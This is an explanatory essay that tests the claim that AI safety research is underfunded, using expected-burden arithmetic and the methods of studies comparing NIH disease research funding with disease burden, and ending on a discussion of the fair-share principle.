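# Is AI Safety Research Underfunded? Testing the Claim with Methods from Disease-Burden Studies

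## What it means to say that AI safety research is underfunded

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to reduce harm from AI systems, especially severe harm from advanced ones. It includes testing what a model could help an attacker do, finding ways to keep models under human control, and studying how models work internally. Companies, governments and charities fund it, but far more money goes to capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable or efficient. Many people inside and outside the field say that safety research gets too little money for the size of the risk.

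*专访张宏江* (程, 2026) is an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai with Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang said that current funding for AI safety research is far from enough, and that more effort should go into testing whether models are reliable and safe than into extending what they can do. He recalled a Berkeley professor asking, at a meeting in Oxford three years earlier, what share of research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. The interviewer guessed 95%. Zhang replied that nuclear power cannot be allowed to go wrong, and pointed to Chernobyl, where one accident brought decades of disaster.

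It is hard to say what evidence would prove Zhang wrong, because "far from enough" does not specify how much would be enough. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes a similar claim that evidence could disprove. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the number comes from a model with stated assumptions. In about a third of the 10 million simulations Jones ran, the right amount was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending did nothing to reduce it. Evidence that the real world is like those simulations would disprove his claim.

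### Three meanings

The claim has at least three meanings, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

It may mean that AI safety gets less than its share of burden. Burden is the total harm that a disease or hazard causes in a period, and researchers usually count it in deaths or in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The count adds the years lost to early death to the years lived with disability, after multiplying the latter by a weight for severity. For a person who lives ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 and then dies 25 years early, the sum is:

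10 years × 0.2 = 2 DALYs from disability  
2 + 25 years lost to early death = 27 DALYs

No AI catastrophe has caused any DALYs so far, so comparing one with a disease requires calculating its expected harm, which is the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. Expected burden is this figure divided by the number of years in which the event might happen. If there were a 1% chance of an event in the next 20 years that would kill all 8 billion people, the expected harm would be 80 million deaths, and the expected burden would be 4 million deaths a year. This would be an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

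*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the same arithmetic to equate a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of such an event with saving about 80 million lives. It also estimates that AI risks receive less than 1% of the investment that global health does. This is close to, but not quite, a claim about shares of burden, because 80,000 Hours also considers how solvable each problem is.

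Economists, by contrast, tend to call a field underfunded when another dollar spent on it would still be worth its cost. This depends on the marginal return, which is the reduction in harm from the next dollar, rather than the average return. The two can differ greatly, so what a typical dollar has achieved is a poor guide to what one more could do. In a data set of health treatments that 80,000 Hours describes, the best treatments reduced about 10 times as much ill health per dollar as the mean and 60 times as much as the median. Errors in the original analysis had overstated the top result, but the best treatments remained well above the average after correction.

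Weighing a reduction in deaths against its cost also requires a monetary value for preventing a death. Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount they assign to preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. It is not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they together pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head in the United States. This is the value of removing the whole risk. Jones also needs a model to estimate how much of the risk a given research budget would remove.

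Zhang's complaint compares safety research with capability research, so it belongs to neither kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the same comparison. Its stated aim is to drive investment so that safety research keeps pace with capabilities. Such comparisons require someone to decide the right ratio, and nuclear power, a favourite source, yields very different answers. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute (computing power) to safety once models reach a certain level of ability. That figure is the midpoint of the 20–30% that ptd gives as safety's share of a nuclear plant's capital costs. Zhang's interviewer,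 guessing at safety's share of nuclear research money, said 95%.

The ratio can also change when nothing about safety has changed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. Any research field looks tiny next to that sum, which covers much more than research.

A better argument for looking at the two kinds of research together comes from a model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra compute for safety comes out of capability research, each new capability arrives later. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for it, but the world also spends longer exposed to the risk at each level. If the extra compute comes from customers, capabilities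 arrive on the same dates as before. With Gan's baseline numbers, taking the compute only from customers brought the danger within one percentage point of its level under the best rule tested that also cut capability research. In that model, most of the reduction in danger came from the amount of safety work, and holding capability research back added little. Other assumptions could change this.

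An invented example shows how the meanings differ. A public funder spends $100 million a year on research into two conditions: a lung disease caused by an industrial solvent, and an inherited blood disorder. Together they account for 100,000 DALYs a year. The funder values one DALY at $100,000.

| | Lung disease | Blood disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burden | 80% | 20% |
| Share of research money | 50% | 50% |
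| DALYs the next $1 million would avert | 5 | 50 |
| Cost of averting one more DALY | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The lung disease is underfunded relative to its share of burden, but its researchers have run short of promising ideas, and another dollar would buy only fifty cents' worth of health. The blood disorder already gets more than its share, but the funder should still spend more on it, because $20,000 there buys health worth $100,000. Suppose that the solvent's makers spend $1 billion a year on developing stronger solvents, so that research on the lung disease gets five cents for every dollar they spend. This ratio doesn't change any number in the table. The makers' spending might change next decade's table, though, if stronger solvents make more people ill. The most sensible reading of complaints like Zhang's is probably that spending on capability predicts future burden.

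### Which research counts

All three meanings require a count of the money, which depends on what qualifies as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Their definition includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They also document that safety researchers commonly describe the field as if it dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems. The agenda of Bengio and colleagues is closer to the broad definition, with sections on sexual abuse images and users' mental health as well as on loss of control. The 80,000 Hours estimate of about 1,000 people covers only work on alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to act as intended and containing them if they do not.

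Defining AI safety more broadly raises the spending total, but it also raises the burden, because abuse images and biased decisions already hurt people. Someone who uses a broad definition to count harm and a narrow one to count spending will find underfunding whatever the facts are.

Mixed-purpose research makes AI both safer and more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training favours answers like the ones they preferred. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the ways of reducing harm, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful, which customers would see as a capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, and they count anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. They concede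 that a precise definition is hard to give. Their rule suits their purpose, which is to stop companies from passing off capability work as something else, but using it to measure how neglected safety is would give the lowest defensible total for safety research.

### Disease research as a model

Health researchers have long dealt with complaints that research is underfunded, and their field is unusually well suited to testing them. There are many diseases, so researchers can check whether the more harmful ones get more money. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder, supports research on most of them, and decades of its budgets are on record. The harm from diseases as different as asthma and breast cancer can be measured in the same units, such as deaths or disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Since the 1990s, researchers have compared NIH funding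 with disease burden and found that funding matches burden only loosely.

AI risk differs from a disease like asthma in three ways. The most obvious is that the main harm has not happened. Researchers estimate the burden of asthma from death records and health surveys, which limit how much people can disagree about it. The burden of an AI catastrophe depends on a probability that no record can settle. Some AI harms are already occurring, and Bengio and colleagues describe incidents that affect millions of users, but these are not what most people have in mind when they call AI safety research underfunded.

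The harm from AI may also happen only once. If deaths from a disease keep rising, funders can see that the research has not worked and try something else. After an extinction, nobody would be left to do that. Until then, it is hard to tell whether the world has avoided disaster through excellent safety research or through luck. 80,000 Hours, which argues for a huge increase in research on AI alignment and control, admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to recognise than progress in global health.

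Much of the money is also private. Zhang contrasts frontier models, most of which are built by commercial companies competing for profit and market position, with nuclear testing, which a few state bodies mostly carried out. No public budget lists what these companies spend on safety, so outsiders depend on what they choose to publish. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took its headline figure from that snapshot.

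Private funding also gives a reason to suspect underfunding that doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and that its results spill over to others. A company that pays for a discovery shares the benefit with rivals that paid nothing, so it will tend to spend less than the discovery is worth to everyone. Governments give research grants for the same reason. Jones, talking to Gilson, adds a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. A lab reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing, and that it may be safer than the others, so it keeps racing.

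However, some people Mills cites expect liability to push companies to make safe products. If they are right, the shortfall will be smaller than the spillover argument implies. The shortfall may also be hard to see, because a company that makes its product safe as part of normal development may never record the cost as "safety".

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the comparison with disease can prove. Some think research money should be proportional to burden, so a field that gets much less than its share is underfunded. Others think spending should rise until another dollar is no longer worth spending, whatever the field's share. Sceptics answer that such comparisons cannot show underfunding at all. The disagreement depends on how large the risk is, how much funders already spend, what more money would buy, and how far research budgets reflect advocacy instead of need.

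## How studies compare disease research funding with disease burden

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared what the NIH spent on each of 29 conditions in 1996 with six measures of the harm the condition caused. Funding was unrelated to the number of new cases, the number of existing cases or the days patients spent in hospital. It was weakly related to deaths and years of life lost. Its correlation with DALYs was much stronger, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Most later researchers have kept the basic design and the use of DALYs.

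### From two lists to a fitted line

Studies first have to match spending to diseases, because the NIH reports its spending by its own categories, while DALYs usually come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which sorts illnesses differently. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, started from 285 NIH categories and matched 46 diseases, which received $23.7 billion in 2019, about 60% of the NIH's money. *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding*, which covers only skin diseases, instead used a separate search of the NIH's grants database for each of 15 conditions.

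Comparisons can mislead when the funding and burden categories cover different conditions. Ballreich and colleagues list digestive diseases among the most generously funded, with $2.2 billion in NIH funding and only 0.6% of DALYs. But the NIH category probably includes conditions, such as cirrhosis, that the burden data count elsewhere. If so, these figures overstate how generously digestive diseases are funded relative to their burden.

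The next step is to take logarithms of both lists. NIH funding in 2019 ran from $11 million for eating disorders to $3 billion for HIV/AIDS, and on an ordinary scale the few largest budgets would dominate any calculation. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from $10 million to $100 million is as long as the step from $100 million to $1 billion. Researchers then fit a straight line:

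ln(funding) = a + b × ln(DALYs) + residual

The slope b is the elasticity of funding to burden, meaning the percentage difference in funding that goes with a 1% difference in DALYs. A slope of 1 would mean that funding was proportional to burden. Ballreich and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.55 for 2019. At that slope, a disease with ten times the DALYs of another gets about three and a half times the funding, or roughly a third as much per DALY.

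The line's R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in funding that it accounts for, was 0.29. Other factors, including errors in the data, account for the remaining 71%. Elasticity can be high even when R² is low, if funding rises steeply with burden on average but individual diseases lie far from the line.

The last item is the residual, the gap between what a disease receives and what the line predicts. Ballreich and colleagues do not print the constant a, but a line fitted this way always passes through the average of the logged data. Calculated from their tables, that average point is a disease with about 750,000 DALYs and $250 million of funding. HIV/AIDS had about 415,000 DALYs in 2019, so its predicted funding is:

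415,000 ÷ 750,000 = 0.55 of the average burden  
0.55 to the power 0.55 = 0.72 of the average funding  
0.72 × $250 million = $180 million

The NIH spent $3.04 billion on HIV/AIDS, about 17 times the predicted amount, so the residual is about $2.9 billion. Comparing shares is simpler and gives a similar answer. HIV/AIDS caused 0.4% of DALYs in the United States but received 7.7% of NIH funding. A 0.4% share would have been about $160 million.

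The two methods don't always agree so well. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition that often follows years of smoking, caused 4.5% of DALYs and received $112 million. A proportional share would have been $1.8 billion, but the line predicts about $700 million. The line's prediction is lower because it reflects how the NIH usually funds diseases, and the NIH usually gives diseases with a large burden less money per DALY. Such a disease could fall on the line and still receive much less than a proportional share.

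The line also runs through the middle of the data, so some diseases will lie above it and others below it however much the NIH spends in total. If Congress doubled every disease's budget, the elasticity and the R² would stay the same, and HIV/AIDS would still receive 17 times what the line predicts. A residual measures a disease's funding relative to that of other diseases, so it can't show whether the whole budget is too small.

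### What the NIH studies found

In 1998 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that the NIH give more weight to disease burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) checked whether this had happened by repeating an earlier analysis of 1996 funding with 2006 funding. It used burden data from 2004, since officials setting a budget only have figures that are a year or two old. DALYs explained 33% of the variation in funding, against 39% in 1996. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* (Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues, 2022) found 31% for 38 diseases, and the result held when HIV/AIDS was excluded.

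| Study | Conditions | Year of funding | Variation explained by DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 29 | 1996 | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 29 | 2006 | 33% |
| Nimgaonkar and colleagues | 38 | 2017 | 31% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 46 | 2019 | 29% |

The samples are too small to confirm the apparent steady decline in the last column, and the lists of diseases differ between studies. With 29 conditions, an R² of about 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The table does show that funding and burden have been correlated, though only loosely, for more than twenty years, with no sign that the Institute of Medicine's advice strengthened the relationship.

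Residuals for single diseases are much less stable. In 1996, perinatal conditions, which affect babies around the time of birth, received $124 million less than predicted (in 2006 dollars), and in 2006 they received $297 million more than predicted. The ranking also depends on whether the shortfall is measured in dollars or as a share of predicted funding. Gillum and colleagues call depression the most underfunded condition because it fell $719 million short of its prediction. As a share, COPD's shortfall was larger, since it received a tenth of its predicted funding while depression received about a third.

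Whether a disease appears underfunded also depends on the line fitted to the data. Gillum and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts no funding for a disease with no burden and accounts for hospital stays and charges. Dementia funding went from $18 million above the predicted amount to $524 million below it. AIDS funding was at least $1.8 billion above the prediction in every version. A claim of underfunding based on a residual is weak unless it holds under such changes to the model.

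The choice of burden measure also affects the results. Gross and colleagues found that AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia were generously funded relative to deaths, years of life lost and DALYs, but that the result for some other diseases depended on the measure. Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) used a larger sample of 107 diseases and measured burden by deaths and hospitalisations instead of DALYs. They found that both measures were strongly related to NIH funding in 2008, although they had appeared to have little or no relation to funding in the 1996 data. Funding for clinical trials and other applied work seemed to follow burden more closely than other funding did, which makes sense if Congress and patient groups can influence which diseases trials address more easily than they can influence basic research.

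### Why one study finds almost no relationship

Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, report a much weaker relationship between funding and burden, with R² values below 0.03 for 27 conditions. They conclude that burden has had little influence on the NIH's allocations since the 1990s. All 27 conditions are among the 29 that Gross and colleagues used, and Carter and Gevorkian took their data for the early years from the previous published studies. They also write that they followed those studies' methods.

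In one respect they did not. Gillum and colleagues took logarithms, whereas Carter and Gevorkian correlated plain percentages of funding with plain percentages of burden. Gillum and colleagues printed their data, so anyone can run both versions on the same 29 conditions. The R² between DALYs and funding comes out as follows:

| | All 29 conditions | Without AIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain values | 0.006 | 0.08 |
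| Logarithms | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from whether funding is measured in plain dollars or logarithms. AIDS received $2.9 billion in 2006, seven times the average across conditions, and its budget accounts for about three quarters of the variance in plain dollars. Because AIDS also had a below-average burden, a line that predicts funding from burden has almost no chance of explaining that variance. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of this outlier while keeping AIDS in the data.

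Without AIDS, the unlogged model fits better, but still much worse than the logged one. Carter and Gevorkian also found a weak fit when they excluded HIV/AIDS from their main analysis. Their R² values for 2019 ranged from 0.008 to 0.051, depending on the measure of burden.

The choice of diseases explains less, and it can't explain the gap between Carter and Gevorkian's result and Gillum and colleagues', because their lists are nearly identical. But it does affect the plain correlation. In Ballreich and colleagues' longer list of 46 diseases, the plain correlation for 2019 was 0.34 (an R² of about 0.12). That list includes drug use disorders, which caused 5.5% of DALYs and received $1.6 billion. A single disease with a high burden and a large budget can raise the plain correlation, just as AIDS lowers it.

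*Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* compares ranks for foreign aid, which avoids the question of scale because taking logarithms does not change the order of the diseases. For Gillum and colleagues' 29 conditions, the rank correlation between DALYs and funding is 0.59, which squares to 0.35, the same as the logged result. This makes Carter and Gevorkian's "very weak" hard to defend as a general description of NIH funding.

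They have a point about the most burdensome diseases. Using logarithms gives otitis media, an ear infection with 35,000 DALYs, as much weight as depression with 4.6 million, and much of the logged relationship comes from minor conditions with small budgets. Among the 15 conditions with more than 500,000 DALYs in Gillum and colleagues' table, the correlation is slightly negative even in logarithms, with or without AIDS. Among the 15 most burdensome diseases in the 2019 data, the relationship is positive but very weak, with an R² of about 0.05. Burden therefore helps to predict whether a disease gets tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but it predicts very little about funding among the diseases that do the most harm. With only 15 cases, though, a modest relationship could easily go undetected.

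### Budgets that repeat themselves

Ballreich and colleagues found that past funding predicted the NIH's spending on a disease much better than burden did. Spending in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in 2019 spending across diseases, three times as much as DALYs did. When they put 2008 funding into the same model as DALYs and the cost of medical care, only past funding remained statistically significant. They found much the same over a 23-year gap, using 1996 funding for the original 29 diseases.

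They take this as evidence that changing health needs play a limited role in the NIH's decisions. The loss of significance is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Their combined model includes DALYs for both 2019 and 2008, which are so similar that a regression cannot estimate their separate effects precisely. The standard error on 2019 DALYs rises from 0.13 to 0.45. The coefficients are 0.55 for 2019 and −0.54 for 2008, which nearly cancel for a disease whose burden stayed the same, so together they roughly measure the effect of a change in burden. A 10% rise in burden went with about 5% more funding than the 2008 budget would predict, but the margin of error runs from 3% less to 15% more. These results are consistent both with an NIH that ignores changes in burden and with one that follows them closely.

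Across the 46 diseases, the correlation between the change in burden and the change in funding was only 0.08. For some diseases, the two moved in the same direction. The share of DALYs due to drug use disorders grew by 58% and their funding by 25%, after inflation, while HIV/AIDS's share of DALYs fell by 40% and its funding by 19%. But the largest change in funding was for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, where spending rose from $530 million to $2.4 billion while their share of DALYs grew by only 4%. Carter and Gevorkian attribute this increase to a political decision to expand Alzheimer's research, and say it caused the fall in their correlations from 2016.

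Inertia also appears in the budgets of the NIH's institutes, each of which covers an organ, a disease or a field. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found that older institutes tended to have larger budgets, with a correlation of 0.64 between an institute's age in 1998 and the logarithm of its budget. Ballreich and colleagues think funding stays stable because scientists and NIH staff have built careers around particular diseases and want to keep the money coming. Defenders of stable budgets can argue that some fields offer better scientific prospects than others, but Ballreich and colleagues find this explanation less likely because they doubt that the same diseases stayed the most promising for two decades.

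For a newly recognised danger, the persistence of funding from year to year may matter more than its elasticity with respect to burden. Research on the danger has no earlier budget to carry forward, so funding could start far below what the danger's share of burden would suggest and stay there for years.

### When burden moves and research does not

Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts*, looked for the same inertia worldwide. They counted papers instead of dollars because there is no global equivalent of the NIH's list of research spending by disease. They used a language model to link the subject headings of medical papers to diseases in the burden data. This gave 8.6 million links from 6.7 million papers for 1999 to 2021, since one paper can concern several diseases. A weakness of this method is that a small laboratory study counts as much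 as a trial with thousands of patients.

To measure the mismatch, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of expressing how far one set of shares lies from another. With p as a disease's share of DALYs and q as its share of research, it is:

D = sum over all diseases of p × ln(p ÷ q)

D is zero when every disease's share of research equals its share of burden, and it grows as the two drift apart. The invented lung disease and blood disorder from the previous section can serve as an example. The lung disease causes 80% of the burden, the blood disorder causes 20%, and each gets half of the research:

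0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19

Suppose that factories then install better ventilation, and the lung disease falls to 70% of the total burden. Nobody moves any research:

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153 = 0.08

The divergence has more than halved, although every scientist is still working on the same disease as before.

Because the formula multiplies each term by p, too little research on a high-burden disease raises D more than too much research on a low-burden one. D is 0.14 for a disease with 10% of the burden and 1% of the research, but only 0.07 for a disease with 1% of the burden and 10% of the research. Schmallenbach and colleagues tried three other measures of divergence and got consistent results.

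Schmallenbach and colleagues found that D fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 across 16 broad categories of disease, meaning that research came to match disease burden more closely. The fall came almost entirely from changes in the burden, not in research. When they held each disease's share of research at its 1999 level and let only the burden change, D fell almost exactly as it had in the real data. When they held the burden fixed and let only research change, D did not fall.

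Much as in the ventilation example, respiratory infections, gut infections, malnutrition and the dangers of childbirth and early infancy had shrunk as a share of the world's burden, which brought the distribution of burden closer to the existing distribution of research. Cardiovascular disease's share of DALYs grew by about four percentage points, but its share of research hardly changed. Schmallenbach and colleagues also compared each year's burden with the research published ten years later and found no sign that research had adjusted.

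This is stronger evidence of inertia than the NIH regressions, because it covers two decades and doesn't depend on a single funder. Research could still have shifted within the 16 categories, such as from one kind of heart disease to another, though the authors report the same pattern with finer categories. They also think it plausible that the match would have improved further if researchers had responded more directly to changing health needs.

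### The exception of COVID-19

Research shifted quickly toward respiratory infections in 2020. Schmallenbach and colleagues count COVID-19 under respiratory infections and tuberculosis, a category that rose from 8% of the world's DALYs in 2019 to 16% in 2021. The category's share of research rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%. Research is usually said to change slowly because scientists are reluctant to leave their specialties and new scientists take years to train, but neither obstacle prevented this shift.

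In *What Drives Innovation*, Agarwal and Gaule (2022) found that the elasticity of research and development to market size across the deadliest diseases is about one half, so a disease with four times the market attracts about twice the effort. The elasticity of NIH funding to DALYs is similar, even though the money and the motives are different. The response to COVID-19 was 4 to 26 times what its market size implied, which is far outside the normal pattern even at the low end.

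The number of clinical trials started worldwide rose by 38% in 2020, while the number unrelated to COVID-19 fell by less than 2%, according to Agarwal and Gaule. So, at least in an emergency, more money for one problem doesn't have to come out of another's budget.

COVID-19 was also killing many people when funders paid for research on it. Advocates of more AI safety research want funders to act before the main harm occurs, and the pandemic response is weak evidence of whether funders would do that.

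### Other influences, and the question of cause

There might be good reasons for research funding not to match disease burden closely. Some diseases may offer better scientific opportunities, and a company may avoid a disease whose patients cannot pay. Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*, tried to separate these influences. They followed 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019 and measured burden by deaths, scientific opportunity by the number of publications, and potential revenue by medical spending. They used the number of industry-sponsored clinical trials to measure private investment, which companies do not report by disease.

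With the other factors held constant, diseases with 1% more deaths received 0.25% more NIH funding and had 0.16% more private trials. Companies ran more trials where revenue and scientific opportunity were higher, but NIH funding was barely related to either. If that is right, scientific opportunity is a weak justification for the mismatch between NIH funding and disease burden.

The studies behind the elasticities of 0.55 and 0.25 measured burden differently, so the gap between them can't be read as the effect of these controls. Ballreich and colleagues used DALYs, while Cabral and colleagues used deaths, which miss conditions such as depression that disable many more people than they kill. In Gillum and colleagues' data, a doubling of deaths went with 12% more funding, an elasticity of about 0.16 without any controls, so 0.25 is not low for a study based on deaths.

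Publication counts are also a flawed measure of opportunity. A field may produce many papers because it offers many chances for discovery, or because the NIH has paid for it generously for decades. In the second case, controlling for publications also partly controls for past funding, which removes from the estimate some of any influence that burden had on that funding. Cabral and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures are imperfect.

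Past funding raises the same difficulty in Ballreich and colleagues' model. If the NIH had set its budgets in the 1990s strictly by burden and never revised them, funding in 2008 would predict funding in 2019 almost perfectly, and burden would add nothing to the prediction, even though it had determined every budget. The persistence of funding shows that the NIH rarely updates its allocations, but a regression that starts in 2008 cannot show how the NIH first set them.

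A disease may also appear overfunded in the regression because research has already reduced its burden. HIV/AIDS has the largest residual in these studies partly because treatment works. Nimgaonkar and colleagues report that annual US deaths from the disease fell from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, largely because of drugs developed through a concentrated research effort. Its research budget was set when AIDS was a leading killer of young adults, and now looks excessive relative to the remaining burden.

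A positive relationship between funding and burden can also mislead. Nimgaonkar and colleagues found that diseases with more NIH funding in 2007 had more DALYs in 2017, and they interpret this in their abstract as implying "a beneficial impact of research". Taken at face value, the correlation would, if anything, suggest that research harms health. The most likely explanation is that the same diseases were burdensome in both years and received more funding for that reason. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that their correlations cannot establish causation, which is a sounder conclusion than the one in the abstract.

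Following diseases over time helps only if researchers use the changes within each disease. Cabral and colleagues have twenty years of data, but their main model adjusts for differences between years, not for lasting differences between diseases, so it still mostly compares one disease with another. Any lasting difference between heart disease and HIV/AIDS, such as an old and well-connected institute, could therefore affect the result.

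A better test of whether burden drives funding needs a disease whose burden changes for reasons unrelated to research or politics. COVID-19 comes closest, since the virus was new and no earlier research budget had shaped its toll. But the pandemic also closed schools, shut down economies and created an enormous potential market for the first vaccine, so nobody can tell how much of the research funding was a response to deaths.

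## The view that research money should follow burden

A loose match between funding and burden is a fault only if the two should match. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that they should. Under Kitcher's fair-share principle, a disease that causes 10% of the suffering from all diseases should get 10% of the money for health research. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, quotes Kitcher's most recent statement of the principle, which opens by "waiving considerations of tractability", that is, how easily researchers could make progress on each disease.

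Kitcher's main concern was the 10/90 gap. The Global Forum for Health Research reported in 2000 that less than 10% of the world's spending on health research went to conditions that caused 90% of the disease burden. Even at exactly 10%, the other conditions would have received 81 times as much research money per DALY. Flory and Kitcher compared malaria's and tuberculosis's shares of global research money with their shares of deaths and concluded that both were underfunded. Measuring burden in DALYs instead of deaths made little difference, because both diseases kill many young people. Kitcher later wrote that many diseases of the poor receive about a hundredth of their fair share.

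### The case for proportional shares

Proportional funding is appealing because it provides the same sum for every year of healthy life lost, regardless of who loses it or how well organised the patients are. In 2019, by contrast, the NIH spent about $7,300 on HIV/AIDS research for each DALY the disease caused in the United States, and about $25 for each DALY from COPD. Someone losing a year of healthy life to COPD might reasonably ask why that year attracts about 300 times less research money.

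The rule is also easy to check, since anyone can compare a funder's budgets with the DALYs for each disease. A patient group that wants more money has to show that its disease does more harm. Lobbyists could still try to influence the burden figures, but death records are harder to distort than a committee's opinion of which disease deserves a new programme.

Ignoring tractability guards against a common error. Past funding can make a field look promising, so a funder that chooses promising fields may keep funding the same ones. Under a rule based on burden, a new field wouldn't need a record of past work to qualify for funding.

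Some supporters go further. Yao and colleagues, whom Wang quotes, assume that proportional funding brings society the greatest benefit. This is true if the same percentage increase in any disease's budget removes the same percentage of its burden. Take the invented lung disease and blood disorder again, with 80,000 and 20,000 DALYs a year, but suppose this time that 1% more money averts 0.1% of the DALYs from either. If each has $50 million, another $1 million is a 2% increase:

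Lung disease: 0.2% × 80,000 = 160 DALYs averted  
Blood disorder: 0.2% × 20,000 = 40 DALYs averted

The funder should move money to the lung disease. Once the budgets reach $80 million and $20 million, another $1 million adds 1.25% to one and 5% to the other:

Lung disease: 0.125% × 80,000 = 100 DALYs averted  
Blood disorder: 0.5% × 20,000 = 100 DALYs averted

The budgets are now proportional to burden, and moving money between them no longer helps. So the rule is efficient when diseases are equally tractable in this sense. In the earlier version of the example, where the lung researchers had run short of ideas, the same split would waste money.

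### Severity, cost and causes

Total DALYs don't show how badly each person suffers. Wang notes that in 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs, while malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. If all four conditions were equally tractable, the fair-share principle would give each pair almost the same research money, even though back pain does not directly kill anyone.

The philosopher Joseph Millum accepts a proportional rule when scientific opportunities are equal, but gives extra weight to the burden of people whose health is worst. If every DALY from malaria and tuberculosis counted three times, those diseases would get 77% of the money for the two pairs instead of 53%. If it counted ten times, they would get 92%. Millum's view does not determine the right weight, and Wang points out that every view that favours the worst off has this problem.

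The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) lists low back pain and neck pain among the conditions that received disproportionately little NIH funding in 2021. Someone who accepts Millum's weighting might see nothing wrong with that. The report suggests another possible explanation, that pain is hard to study because it is subjective and often has no known cause.

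Wang also separates tractability from cost-effectiveness. For example, researchers may see a clear path to cancer treatments that use radioactive drugs, but the raw materials are very expensive. Even if every disease were equally tractable, a funder would still have to decide whether the likely results were worth the price.

Wang's most original objection is to the burden data. The Global Burden of Disease study assigns each death to exactly one cause, usually a biological one such as an infection or a tumour. If a person with both HIV and tuberculosis dies, the study counts the death under HIV. Smoking and poor education are not on its list of causes, so a budget that follows burden gives them no share. Wang argues that this steers money towards biomedical research and away from public health research, which could do more to reduce health inequalities.

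That doesn't follow from the principle alone, because a funder could spend lung cancer's share on research into helping people stop smoking. But such research would also prevent heart disease and other cancers, so without coordination it might be funded from every disease's budget or from none. Wang proposes parallel versions of the burden data, including one that lists social causes and another that groups rare diseases. These would fill the gaps, but a funder could then pick whichever version suited its plans, and the rule would lose much of its protection against lobbying.

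The list also includes harms that health researchers are poorly placed to prevent. Following the list strictly would mean spending 2–3% of health research money on road injuries. Wang thinks safer roads and lower speed limits, paid for from a transport budget, may be a better answer.

Even when a disease clearly belongs on the list, whether it looks underfunded depends on which budget the funder divides. Stuckler and colleagues found that the World Health Organization spent 87% of its budget on infectious diseases between 1994 and 2007, although they caused less than 15% of the world's deaths and DALYs. Infectious diseases as a group look overfunded in that budget, but malaria and tuberculosis look badly underfunded in Flory and Kitcher's comparison, which uses the world's research money.

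Flory and Kitcher argued that rich countries could afford to keep cancer research funding at about its current level and raise funding for other diseases, such as malaria, to the same rate relative to their burden. The cost depends on which disease's rate is used as the standard. To match the rate for HIV/AIDS, the NIH would need about $760 billion a year, 19 times its 2019 budget.

### Proportional shares as a starting point

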